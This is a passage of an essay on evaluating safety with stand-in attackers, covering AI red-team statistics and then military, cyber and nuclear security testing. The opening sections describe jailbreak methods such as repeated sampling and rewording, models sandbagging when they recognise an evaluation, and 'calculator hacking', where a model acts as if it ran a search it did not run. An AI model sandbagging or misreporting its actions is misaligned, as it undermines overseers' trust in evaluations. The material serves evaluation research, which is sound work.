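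Failures by a very weak stand-in provide almost no evidence of safety. Suppose novices would succeed in 2% of campaigns with a dangerous model and in none with an acceptable one. Ten failures would multiply the odds of danger by 0.82, so an evaluator who began at 50% would still put the chance of danger at 45%. If the novices could not succeed with either model, q₁ and q₀ would both be zero, and no number of failures would change the odds. Similarly, in medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that reviewers who read that a drug caused no serious harm ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

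A control can also be misleading if the tested model recognizes the evaluation and deliberately underperforms while the reference model does not. The measured q₁ will then be too high, and the null result will look stronger than it is. Estimating q₀ is even harder because it requires a model that the evaluator already knows to be acceptable. As a fallback, Kaur assumes the highest plausible q₀, which gives a cautious estimate of the evidence's strength.

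### What an attack success rate leaves out

Many red-team studies report only an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. This rate gives no information about q₀, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that two success rates often measure different things. In one of its examples, researchers credited a jailbreaking method called Generation Exploitation with an 89% success rate, against 31% for an older method, GCG. For Generation Exploitation they drew 392 answers to each harmful request and judged the most promising one, while for GCG they drew only one answer. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

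Simply repeating a request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. In an experiment described in the same paper, Llama 2, an older model from Meta, received each of 160 requests fifty times, without any jailbreak but with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study had found a success rate of 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model, though it judged success differently. Some of the requests were barely harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, adds that when some requests are much harder than others, the average success rate rises more slowly with repetition than the formula for a single request suggests. It recommends reporting the full spread of success rates across requests, from which readers can calculate the result for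 any number of tries.

Errors in judging also affect null results. The judge, often another AI model, decides which answers count as harmful. If it catches a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the failures, a true success rate α is measured as *t*α + *f*(1 − α). *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which two equally vulnerable models have measured success rates of 46% and 60%, although the judge is 80% accurate on both. In the campaign with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, a judge that missed half of all successes would lower the rates to 0.45 and 0.05, and one apparent failure would provide 0.79 bits of evidence instead of 3.17.

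However many tries it took, one answer that really is harmful still proves that the model can produce it.

### From the testers to the attackers

Even if the campaigns are independent and the judge is accurate, the bound applies only to the testers. Kaur proves that, without a further assumption linking two sets of attacks, a clean result for one puts no limit on the success of the other. For example, all of a model's harmful answers might come from requests that attackers make constantly but testers almost never make.

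One such assumption is that no attacker in the class has more than *c* times the testers' chance of success. The dominance argument supports setting *c* at 1, at least on the same task. If *c* is really 3, the upper bound on an attacker's chance of success rises from 26% to 78% after ten clean campaigns, and from 1% to 3% after 299. More clean campaigns lower the testers' bound but don't help estimate *c*, which requires comparing the testers with the attackers and the test with the crime.

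Kaur compared two standard lists of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts had an average wording similarity of 0.18 with one another and 0.06 with the real queries. This shows the lists don't represent ordinary use. They could still be close to what attackers type, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question.

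In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers took real conversations with earlier models, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Their forecasts of how often the new model would misbehave after release were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which was 21 times too low, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so changes in what users asked mattered less.

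This approach suits common misbehavior with ordinary users, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%).

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from tests that contain none. A harmless answer looks the same whether the chance of a harmful one was one in ten or one in a billion, so they estimated that chance, the elicitation probability *p*, for each query. They then modeled how the largest *p* grows with the number of queries. After the transformation ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), the highest values should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted a line to the ten riskiest test queries and extended it to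 larger numbers of queries.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries has a *p* of 1.1% (ψ = −1.5) and the riskiest of 1,000 has a *p* of 5% (ψ = −1.1). Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.4 to ψ, so the forecast is about 13% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 26% for the riskiest of 100,000.

To test the method, a helpful-only version of Claude wrote queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Their forecasts for the riskiest single query, across all the test sizes they tried, were that close 72% of the time. The average error in these forecasts was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fifty-fold, so some must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared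 with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. The method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights. They also found that Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries.

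All of these estimates depend on which queries the researchers choose. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, and the probabilities changed substantially when they generated the prompts differently. They advise against reading such figures as rates of real-world failure. Jones and colleagues assume that queries after deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that adversaries don't adapt, though they acknowledge that real ones may. Adapting can be as simple as rephrasing a question. Angell and colleagues had another model reword a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes in 25 ways, without attempting a jailbreak. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording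 and 19% with the most effective rewording.

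## What have armed forces learned from stand-in enemies?

Armed forces have compared stand-ins with real attackers for decades, because they cannot practice against the enemy they expect to fight. One of the US Army's full-time opposing forces (OPFOR), the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, fights mock battles against visiting units in California's Mojave Desert, using lasers that register hits. In 2018 the Army said its opposing forces should represent a plausible threat and challenge visiting soldiers in the tasks they have to master. An opposing force that does one well may do the other poorly, and the Army has changed its mind more than once about which to favor.

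### A composite enemy and four real ones

When the Army set up its opposing force (OPFOR) program in 1976, each force copied a particular country, according to The Lightning Press' *FM 100-2 Series*, a guide to the old manuals on Soviet forces. After the Cold War, the Army switched to an enemy defined by what it could do rather than by who it was. The Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) documented this "capabilities-based" model in a series of pamphlets, including the *Light Opposing Force (OPFOR) Operational Art Handbook* (1994).

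The US Army's *Opposing Force Organization Guide* (2007) instructed trainers to use a composite of possible adversaries unless they were rehearsing for a specific mission or contingency and needed maximum fidelity to a real enemy. Even then, they were to fill gaps in their knowledge of that enemy from the composite. To build an enemy, trainers were to establish the type and size of the US unit being trained, choose the tasks it should practice, work out how an enemy would counter each task, and only then pick enemy units that could do so.

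US Army trainers now choose between two sets of manuals on enemy forces, according to Dunn (2020), an intelligence specialist at the Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC). The TC 7-100 series describes a composite enemy. TRADOC's intelligence staff had never found one real force with the equipment, organization and tactics to challenge everything a US brigade might have to do, so they reviewed the tactics of armies and armed groups around the world and combined the best of them into what Dunn calls "the most dangerous adversary the United States could face in a tactical fight". The ATP 7-100 series has separate manuals for Russia, North Korea, China and Iran, each describing how that country's ground forces would probably fight the United States.

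Dunn recommends the composite for exercises that test a unit's general proficiency. The country manuals suit mission rehearsals and other training where success depends on knowing a particular enemy. A brigade that trained only against North Korean tactics might never practice some of its tasks, because those tactics wouldn't require them. But the composite is a mixture that no country fields, so a brigade that trained only against it might not learn the habits of the army it eventually met.

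The composite is close to a bounding adversary, and the country models are close to representative ones. But the composite doesn't guarantee an upper limit, because TRADOC built it from known tactics and around a list of American tasks. *Emulating China's Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training* (Freese, 2025) describes an enemy that would attack the links between a brigade's headquarters, sensors, artillery and supplies, and treat seizing ground as secondary. A brigade could become very good at holding ground against a strong composite force and still be unprepared for such an enemy.

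The Army has since moved back toward copying particular countries. The US Army reports that at a 2024 conference, Ian Sullivan, intelligence chief of its Training and Doctrine Command, recalled the shift from a capabilities-focused opposing force to a threat-based one. The Army's chief of staff had told him that soldiers needed to know the Chinese army as they once knew the Soviets. Trainers now use a fictional country, Olvana, whose forces resemble China's. According to the US Army's *Jungle and arctic training highlighted at AUSA Global Force Symposium*, the main training centers have adopted scenarios set in the Indo-Pacific.

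It is unclear how much the change affects a typical exercise. In *Implementing Chinese Tactics in Training Events, part 1 Defense*, Hunt finds that China's general approach to defense is much like that of the composite, or of almost any modern army. Equipment may matter more. The Army's new training command, T2COM (2026), suggested in January that accurate copies of Chinese combat equipment could make exercises more realistic. Copying a real enemy also means keeping up with changes in how wars are fought. Working groups at the 2024 conference wanted the OPFOR to have better drones, better jamming equipment and more anti-tank missiles, after seeing what these had done in Ukraine. One analyst pointed to hobbyists' racing drones, which fly at more than 80 miles per hour.

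### How to check a surrogate

The Pentagon has stricter rules for stand-ins in weapons tests, where it needs to know whether a radar or missile will work in combat. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these tests. Under its *Threat Representation* guidance, planners first identify which attributes of the enemy weapon are likely to affect the tested system most. The armed service then compares those attributes in the real weapon and its surrogate, which may be a drone, jammer or simulation. This comparison, called validation, should be complete well before the test. DOT&E has to approve the surrogate, and the test plan has to state any major limitation that comes from representing the threat poorly.

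The comparison has to cover individual attributes because a surrogate can be accurate in some respects but not others. The Navy's GQM-163 target flies at supersonic speed, like some anti-ship missiles. But DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a review for fiscal 2025, calls for giving it the ability to weave and dive as those missiles do. Shooting down the current target shows that a ship can hit something fast, but doesn't test whether it can hit something that is also dodging.

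For tests of space systems, DOT&E ranks stand-ins by preference. Testers should use the enemy's actual system if possible, then an accredited, realistic surrogate, then an accredited simulation. As a last resort they may use "white cards", scripted messages that tell the operators what an attack has done, such as cutting off a satellite link. Each step down replaces more of the enemy with the testers' own assumptions. A white card contains only what its author thought of, so it can't expose testers to the unexpected behavior that a real jammer might show. DOT&E also forbids testers to leave out a threat just because the system's designers never planned for it.

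DOT&E and the Defense Intelligence Agency run a joint team that obtains foreign weapons. Testers use the weapons directly, or engineers take them apart to build copies. When a weapon isn't available to examine, the team supplies intelligence on its characteristics. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)* describes the team's database of information on more than 2,000 surrogates, targets, models and pieces of foreign equipment. In fiscal 2025 the team worked on 14 validation efforts, including ones for the F-35 fighter and the B-21 bomber. Its validation process includes estimating the uncertainty in how well a surrogate matches the real weapon.

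Even so, DOT&E reported many shortages that year. The Navy had no mobile target that accurately represented a diesel-electric submarine, and recent shipboard electronic warfare programs had only two validated threat models to test against. Testers needed full-scale targets that resembled modern enemy fighters, and hypersonic targets with a wider range of speeds and maneuvers. Cyber red teams needed more people and more expertise in cloud systems and AI-based attacks. DOT&E found that rival powers were developing weapons faster than the Pentagon could develop validated, detailed models of them.

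### The aggressor aircraft

The US Air Force has "aggressor" squadrons, whose pilots fly as the enemy in training. Felker, a former aggressor pilot, compared their F-16C fighters with modern Russian and Chinese aircraft in a 2020 analysis based on open sources. In his view, a good stand-in must match or exceed the enemy aircraft in each relevant category, which is the dominance condition applied to fighters. His one exception was for rarely needed abilities, such as flying at twice the speed of sound at 50,000 feet, which need only exist somewhere in the fleet.

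The F-16Cs fell short in most categories. They had older radars, no infrared search system and no helmet display for aiming weapons, and only half had a data link for sharing information. Their jamming pods were among the most advanced in the US combat air forces, but the pilots could not make full use of them because the pods were poorly integrated with the aircraft.

The F-16C is also too easy to see on radar. Its radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar, is about 5 square meters, while Felker's benchmark for an advanced enemy fighter is at most 0.5. A radar pulse weakens with the square of the distance on the way out, and the echo weakens again on the way back. For a cross-section σ at distance R, the strength of the returning echo is therefore proportional to σ/R⁴. Setting this equal to the weakest echo the radar can detect gives the maximum range:

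R_max = kσ^(1/4)

where k depends on the radar. The F-16C's cross-section is ten times the benchmark, and the fourth root of ten is about 1.8, so trainees detect the stand-in about 1.8 times farther away than they would detect the real aircraft. If their radar could find the real fighter at 50 nautical miles, it would find the F-16C at 89. With the two sides closing at a combined 1,000 knots, trainees would get more than two extra minutes to prepare. For a stealthier enemy with a cross-section of 0.05 square meters, the ratio would be 3.2.

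Felker warned that shortfalls like these can teach pilots false lessons and distort assessments of their readiness. A squadron that wins because it saw the enemy early may learn tactics that depend on early detection. Felker recommended new radars, data links, infrared sensors and helmet displays, but little could be done about the aircraft's radar cross-section. He also warned that buying the upgrades piecemeal would not bring steady improvement, because the threat comes from a pilot using all the systems together.

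The Air Force responded by using stealth aircraft as aggressors. *65th Aggressor Squadron reactivates at Nellis AFB with aggressor force of F-35s* describes the squadron's return in June 2022. The F-35A meets Felker's benchmark in everything except top speed. But the Air Force planned to give the squadron only 11 of them, while Felker expected China to have built between 100 and 200 of its J-20 stealth fighters by the mid-2020s. Pilots can learn from 11 aircraft what a few stealth fighters do, but not what it is like to face dozens at once. A $6.4 billion contract for privately owned aggressors added aircraft, but most were less capable than the F-16Cs. General Mark Kelly, then head of Air Combat Command, said the service also had to pull stealth aircraft at other bases from their daily work to play the enemy. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E was still asking for enough aggressors to match a peer adversary.

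### Millennium Challenge 2002

A well-equipped stand-in can still represent the enemy poorly if the organizers restrict what it may do. In the summer of 2002, more than 13,500 American service members took part in Millennium Challenge, which combined live maneuvers with linked computer simulations. According to US Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the exercise was meant to assess Rapid Decisive Operations, a set of ideas intended to help US forces win quickly through better information and closer coordination. The scenario was set in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played Red, a rogue commander in the Middle East, against an American force called Blue.

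Van Riper received an ultimatum, watched American ships gather in the Gulf, and decided to strike first. According to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024), his forces attacked from commercial ships and by other unconventional means, and defeated a simulated Navy battle group in ten minutes. The control group running the game then ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper objected that the group had worked backward from the number of ships Blue needed to continue. A retired naval officer had judged the losses much heavier, and he took only one ship off his list after correcting for a simulation fault that had kept Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles.

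Van Riper set out his criticisms in the US Department of Defense's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). For each restriction on Red, he recorded the reason he had heard for it and how much he thought the restriction would damage the assessment. The table lists five of these restrictions.

| Restriction on Red | Organizers' reason | Damage, according to Van Riper |
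|---|---|---|
| No attacks on US forces as they deployed before the game | Blue could not revise its plan in that period | Moderate |
| No significant attacks from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m., except in response to Blue | Too few staff to run the game around the clock | Significant |
| No chemical weapons | They did not fit the Red commander's character | Significant |
| From July 29, orders from the exercise director instead of Van Riper | Blue was not ready for its scheduled landings | Very significant |
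| Surrender of two of four disputed islands | Blue could not gather enough force to take them all | Moderate alone, very significant with other scripting |

Van Riper believed that after July 29, Blue no longer faced an enemy who could win. The control group had Red's air-defense radars switch on so that Blue could destroy them, and planned to turn the defenses off if that didn't work. When Blue could not find the Red commander, controllers scripted his location every day until his scheduled death. Van Riper doubted that anyone could use a scripted event to assess the concepts.

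General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, gave the organizers' side at a press briefing in September, transcribed in the US Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise. The organizers had thousands of real troops on a fixed schedule and had the C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing area with chemicals, a real commander would have waited or gone elsewhere, but the organizers could do neither. Kernan accepted that much of the criticism was valid from Van Riper's position, but "emphatically" denied that the organizers had decided the outcome in advance.

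Kernan also thought the naval defeat was partly an artifact of the exercise's setup. The live ships had to stay in training lanes close to shore, and the simulation moved their computer counterparts to match. The Navy would normally have kept them over the horizon, where their defenses had more time to work. The organizers had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defense systems because the systems kept firing at civilian traffic.

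Both men could be right, since the ships' position favored Red and the later scripting favored Blue. If so, neither the sinking of the fleet nor Blue's eventual success is a good estimate of how a real war would have gone. Some conclusions are more reliable than others. A new communications system kept Blue's commander in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders while he flew across the country. Scripting Red's ground forces does little to weaken that result, although an enemy free to jam the signal might have disrupted the system. The claim that Rapid Decisive Operations can defeat a thinking enemy can be tested only against an enemy free to make its own decisions.

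The most useful finding about the concepts came while Red was still free to surprise Blue. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment's design, said that a new intelligence process meant to let Blue "see all, know all" had "obviously" failed, because Blue's staff did not anticipate the attack. Blue's commander did suspect it. Van Riper quotes an intelligence summary, written more than a week before the game began, that described Red training to hit an American ship with missiles from the air and the surface almost simultaneously. The staff's failure to anticipate the attack matters wherever the ships were. Kernan did not recommend the intelligence process for adoption, and he sent only two of the four main concepts on to the next stage of review. These decisions are some evidence against the charge that the organizers had fixed everything in advance.

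Van Riper's list would be a good model for AI evaluators. They could record the reason for each limit on a stand-in, such as OpenAI's ban on expert help in its browser test of Astra, and how much that limit weakens each conclusion. Readers need to see such a list, however. Van Riper marked his report secret, and the Pentagon released a redacted version only in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it.

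### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Armies can often inspect the enemy's equipment. If they obtain a foreign radar, they can measure its range and build a copy. They can also read the enemy's military textbooks, as Freese does with China's. AI evaluators already have the attacker's main weapon, because it is the model they are testing, but they don't have the attacker to study and may not even know that a particular gang exists. The Pentagon validates a surrogate by comparing each of its values with a measured value for the real threat, and for many AI threat actors no such measurements exist.

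The Army and AI developers also use their results differently. Military training is meant to improve a force. If a brigade loses to the OPFOR because its headquarters was easy to find, and hides it better next time, the exercise was worthwhile even if the OPFOR was unrealistic in other ways. The Army does not conclude from a brigade's victory in the Mojave that no enemy could beat it. AI developers come closer to drawing that kind of conclusion when they release a model partly because a red team failed.

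Weapons testing is a better comparison because its results help show whether a system is fit for combat. DOT&E's rules on validation and stated limitations would also carry over to AI more easily than OPFOR doctrine. But a safeguard against biological weapons may be inadequate even if it stops nine attackers out of ten, a success rate that could still make a missile defense worth buying.

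## How do cyber and nuclear security testers make up for attackers they cannot match?

Banks and nuclear power plants arrange mock attacks on themselves, but the mock attackers are weaker than real ones. A tester who breaks into a bank's computer systems has only a few weeks and must obey the law. The mock terrorists at a nuclear plant may use only the weapons and tactics on an official list. Nobody can compare these mock attackers with a captured original, as the Pentagon can compare a replica missile with a real one. Cyber testers therefore copy documented attacks and get help when they are stuck. The US nuclear regulator instead defines in advance how strong the mock attackers must be.

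### Copying a known group

Threat emulation means imitating the methods of a particular attacker. Many testers rely on ATT&CK, the US nonprofit MITRE's public catalog of techniques that real attackers have used against computer networks. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans* explains how to turn an entry into a plan of attack. In its worked example, MITRE's staff picked a group called APT3, read the public reports on it and noted what its tools could do. They then listed other ways to produce the same behavior, including commands in common red-team software, and arranged the steps in order, from break-in to theft.

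Operators who follow the plan stick to the techniques that APT3 is known to use, but they can choose how to carry them out. If the group's malware steals passwords from a computer's memory, for instance, the operators can use a different program that does the same. MITRE wants defenders to recognize the behavior, because a defense that recognizes only one tool fails when the attacker changes tools.

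MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Library* (2020) now has full plans for imitating 11 groups, including Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit that caused a power outage in Ukraine. It also has 12 "micro" plans for behaviors that many groups share. One covers planting a web shell, a hidden program on a web server through which an intruder can run commands. Micro plans suit defenders who don't know who will attack them, because the plans aren't modeled on any one group.

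MITRE acknowledges that its plans have the same limits as the public reports they are based on. Those reports mostly cover malware, the initial break-in and how attackers control infected machines. Few describe how attackers combine techniques or what they type once they are inside. MITRE filled in these details from its own red-teaming experience, so the order of steps in an APT3 exercise is partly its guess.

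### The attackers nobody wrote about

A plan of this kind can describe only attackers whom somebody detected, investigated and wrote about. Let fᵢ be the share of all intrusions that use method *i*, and dᵢ the chance that such an intrusion ends up in a public report. The method's share of the reports is then

rᵢ = fᵢdᵢ / Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ

Suppose 60 of 100 intrusions begin with a phishing email and 40 with an obscure flaw in network equipment. If half of the phishing cases are publicly reported but only one in twenty of the others are, the reports will describe 30 phishing cases and two equipment cases. Equipment flaws would then account for 40% of intrusions but only 6% of the reports. Testers who chose their scenarios in proportion to the reports would rarely try them.

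This bias probably makes defenses look better than they are, since the missing methods are the ones that defenders fail to notice. Training can make the bias worse, because defenders who practice against phishing will catch more of it, which produces more reports about it. Security companies may also prefer to write about sophisticated state groups rather than petty thieves, which would create a bias in the other direction. The published plans could then be too demanding for a bank that mostly faces petty thieves. In either case, the APT3 plan tests a network only against what people knew of APT3 when they wrote the reports.

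### A test on a working bank

European financial authorities combine emulation with intelligence about the firm being tested. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes their common procedure, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red teaming). An EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires some financial firms to undergo "threat-led penetration testing", normally every three years. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) incorporates the law's requirements for these tests, so a firm that completes a TIBER test also meets those requirements if it satisfies the authorities' formal conditions.

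The testers attack live systems that support the firm's most important functions. The firm's defenders don't know about the test. Only a small control team and the supervising public authority do.

An outside intelligence provider first spends about four to six weeks looking for the firm's leaked passwords, vulnerable software and revealing posts by employees, profiling the groups most likely to attack, and drafting scenarios. The control team selects at least three, which together must threaten the availability, integrity and confidentiality of the firm's systems and data, for example by stopping payments, altering records and stealing customer files. The red team takes another two or three weeks to plan, then has at least 12 weeks to attack. It tries to reach agreed targets, known as flags, and is expected to improvise when its planned route fails.

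One of the three scenarios may be a "scenario-X", which need not be based on evidence about known attackers. The intelligence provider can instead base it on techniques that nobody has seen yet but it expects in the future. This partly corrects the selection effect, but scenario-X is optional and depends on the provider's imagination.

After the attack, the red team and the defenders each write a report. They then replay the events together and look for weaknesses. The firm draws up a plan to fix them, but it isn't given a pass or fail grade.

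### Turning missing time into access

Twelve weeks is a short time to test three scenarios. The security firm mnemonic writes in *Leg-ups in TIBER testing* that testers have four to six weeks per scenario, while an advanced attacker may take six months to two years. That is roughly 4 to 26 times as long. Attackers may also have money from a state or organized crime, can send phishing emails that exploit a pandemic, and don't have to worry about crashing the bank's computers.

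TIBER testers can ask for a *leg-up*, which is help in getting past an obstacle that a real attacker would have had the time or means to overcome. The control team provides it, the supervising authority must approve it, and the testers record it. Testers may not ask the firm to switch off its security controls or hand over a flag. mnemonic recommends giving the least help that will keep the scenario moving, and prefers information to assistance and assistance to access. The table shows three leg-ups from one of mnemonic's tests.

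| Type | Help given | What the testers had to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Network addresses of the target system | Search for them for a week |
| Assistance | An administrator logged in to a server that the testers controlled, so that they could steal the login ticket | Show that they could steal tickets from logged-in accounts |
| Access | The control team planted the testers' web shell on a public server | Try to break in for two weeks, then try again with extra information |

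The conditions in the last column give the defenders a fair chance to notice the testers. For the same reason, mnemonic preferred stealing the administrator's ticket to being given a password. The theft leaves the same traces as a real one, which the defenders might spot.

The web shell was the largest concession. The group the testers were imitating usually breaks in through web servers, but the bank had only a few suitable ones and the testers found no usable flaw in them. mnemonic argued that attackers this skilled had managed such break-ins before, and that the bank would learn more from seeing what happened after a break-in than from having the testers search for weeks more. With the web shell, the testers completed the scenario.

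A simple calculation supports granting it. Suppose each week of trying has an independent 3% chance of finding a way in. Testers then have about a 6% chance of succeeding in two weeks, while an attacker has about a 55% chance in six months and a 96% chance in two years. But if the weekly chance is 0.1%, an attacker has only about a 10% chance even in two years. Two weeks without success are likely in both cases, so the bank can't tell from that result whether a patient attacker would probably get in.

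The leg-up doesn't settle this question either. An attacker's overall chance is

P(reaches target) = P(gets in) × P(reaches target, once in)

Granting access sets the first factor to 1, so the test gives evidence only about the second. If the true values are 10% and 60%, a real attack succeeds 6% of the time, but testers with a leg-up succeed 60% of the time. Their success shows what an intruder could do from that server, but not how likely an intruder is to get there, how long it would take, or whether the defenders would catch someone who had been probing the bank for a year.

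If testers who are given a foothold still fail, their failure is evidence that the bank's inner defenses work, as long as a real attacker would not gain a better foothold. A failure is easier to interpret than a success whenever a stand-in has an extra advantage. AI evaluators give a comparable advantage when they test a helpful-only model. A bank that only wants to find and fix weaknesses does not need to know how likely an attacker is to gain the foothold, but anyone estimating the probability of a successful attack has to get that figure from another source.

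### The attacker on paper

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the stand-in attacker's strength in advance rather than leaving it to be negotiated during the test. It writes a *design basis threat*, the official description of the attacker that a nuclear site must be able to stop, including the number of attackers and their training, weapons, equipment and tactics. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC revised this description after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The details are secret, but the public version describes several well-trained attackers with hand-carried weapons and help from an insider.

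The design basis threat is milder than the worst attack that could happen. NRC staff based the number of attackers on the size of known terrorist cells, and assumed that several cells would not converge on one plant. They left out infiltration by air because past terrorists had rarely used it against fixed sites. Relying on past attacks has the same weakness here as in an emulation plan, since the record can't include methods terrorists haven't tried. The regulations also excuse plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States", a provision regulators adopted in 1967 with Cuba in mind.

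The NRC tests plants against this threat in *force-on-force* exercises, which take two visits, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*. On the first, inspectors study the plant's defenses and run tabletop drills, then plan commando-style attacks on possible weak points with help from active-duty special operations troops. On the second, mock attackers try to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Laser equipment simulates gunfire, and one group of guards plays the defenders while another protects the plant as usual.

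The attackers come from a *composite adversary force*. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Force-on-Force Inspection Program* (2009), its members were security officers from various nuclear plants, and the company that managed it also supplied guards to some plants. The NRC says the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), now manages one such force and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage another. These attackers probably know more about plant security than most terrorists would. But the industry that employs them looks better when they lose, so NRC inspectors and military advisers monitor their preparation and performance.

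Defenders also know more about the exercise than they would about a real attack. The 2009 audit reported that plants received 8 to 12 weeks' notice. GAO's auditors watched three inspections at two sites and saw two lapses in secrecy. During a safety check before one exercise, an employee made gestures that may have shown the guards which targets the attackers would go for that evening. At another inspection, guards could see the attackers getting into position. GAO concluded that such lapses could improve the guards' performance, though it didn't establish that they had. The NRC replied that it had told inspectors to watch for signs of advance knowledge and had revised the procedure for safety checks.

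In two of the mock attacks during one inspection, guards left their outer posts once they had accounted for the number of attackers specified in the design basis threat. This left a gap that the attackers had made in the perimeter unguarded, and a real group with one more member could have entered through it. The NRC raised concerns about the site's defenses, and the owner spent $37 million on improvements before a second inspection, which went well. GAO warned that a plant's ability to stop a real attack depends on how closely that attack resembles the design basis threat.

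### When the defender's costs shape the attacker

The revised threat took effect after a dispute over its contents. In January 2003, NRC staff sent a draft to the industry and other parties. NEI objected to several weapons. It estimated that defending against one would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year after that, and argued that another would make the plants' bullet-resistant shielding obsolete. The staff dropped a number of the weapons and reduced the vehicle bomb to the size that NEI had proposed. But they kept other elements that NEI opposed, such as a violent insider.

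The commissioners who run the NRC then removed two more weapons that the staff thought terrorists could plausibly use against an American plant. One had been found in weapons caches in the United States, and the other was readily available and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. One commissioner considered the weapons typical of an enemy of the United States. Another agreed that their use had become more likely, but wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably defend against them. The commissioners had no agreed criteria for either judgment.

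NRC officials denied that the industry's objections had caused the staff's changes, and attributed them instead to further analysis of the intelligence and of what defenses it was reasonable to require. They had consulted the industry before finishing that analysis so they could act quickly after September 11, and said they had since returned to finishing the analysis before consulting the industry. The NRC also said that detailed criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion, and that the commissioners' reasons were explained in the voting record.

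GAO objected that the process created the appearance of influence and gave outsiders no good way to check for it, though it didn't prove that cost had changed how anyone read the intelligence. It recommended that an office other than the threat assessment staff handle the industry's comments, and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria.

Cost is a legitimate reason not to require a defense. A power company can't be expected to run an air force, and GAO accepted that the commissioners could consider what was reasonable for private guards. But the cost of stopping a weapon is not evidence that terrorists won't use it. A weapon that makes the guards' shielding useless would attract attackers for that reason. If the regulator removes it from the exercise, the guards' success doesn't show whether they could stop an attack that used it, and some other body has to deal with the threat. The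 exercises don't directly test police or other outside forces, so they can't show whether those forces would stop such an attack.

### From running the test to watching it

Plants do much better in these exercises than they once did. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 (47%) could not stop the mock attackers. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and has long criticized the NRC. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 33 exercises in 2025, with 30 rated effective, one marginal and two ineffective. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because the first counts plants and the second counts exercises. Better defenses probably explain much of the improvement, because the NRC made the design basis threat more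 demanding in 2003. But a success rate can also rise because the mock attackers get weaker, so interpreting it requires knowing how the test has changed.

In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the staff said they would evaluate an industry-developed scoring method that limits how many features of the design basis threat an exercise can combine. They want scenarios to remain challenging yet "reasonable for a private security force to defend against". They expect exercises to be more realistic and focus on the most likely features, but acknowledge that people may think the exercises no longer test the full threat. That concern seems justified, because a plant could defend against each feature separately and still lose to attackers who combine them.

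The staff also proposed to stop labeling exercises effective or ineffective, because the labels encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and because simulations and time-outs can distort the outcome. This may help plants learn from their mistakes, which is also the aim of TIBER's rule against pass or fail, but the public will no longer be able to see the failure rate.

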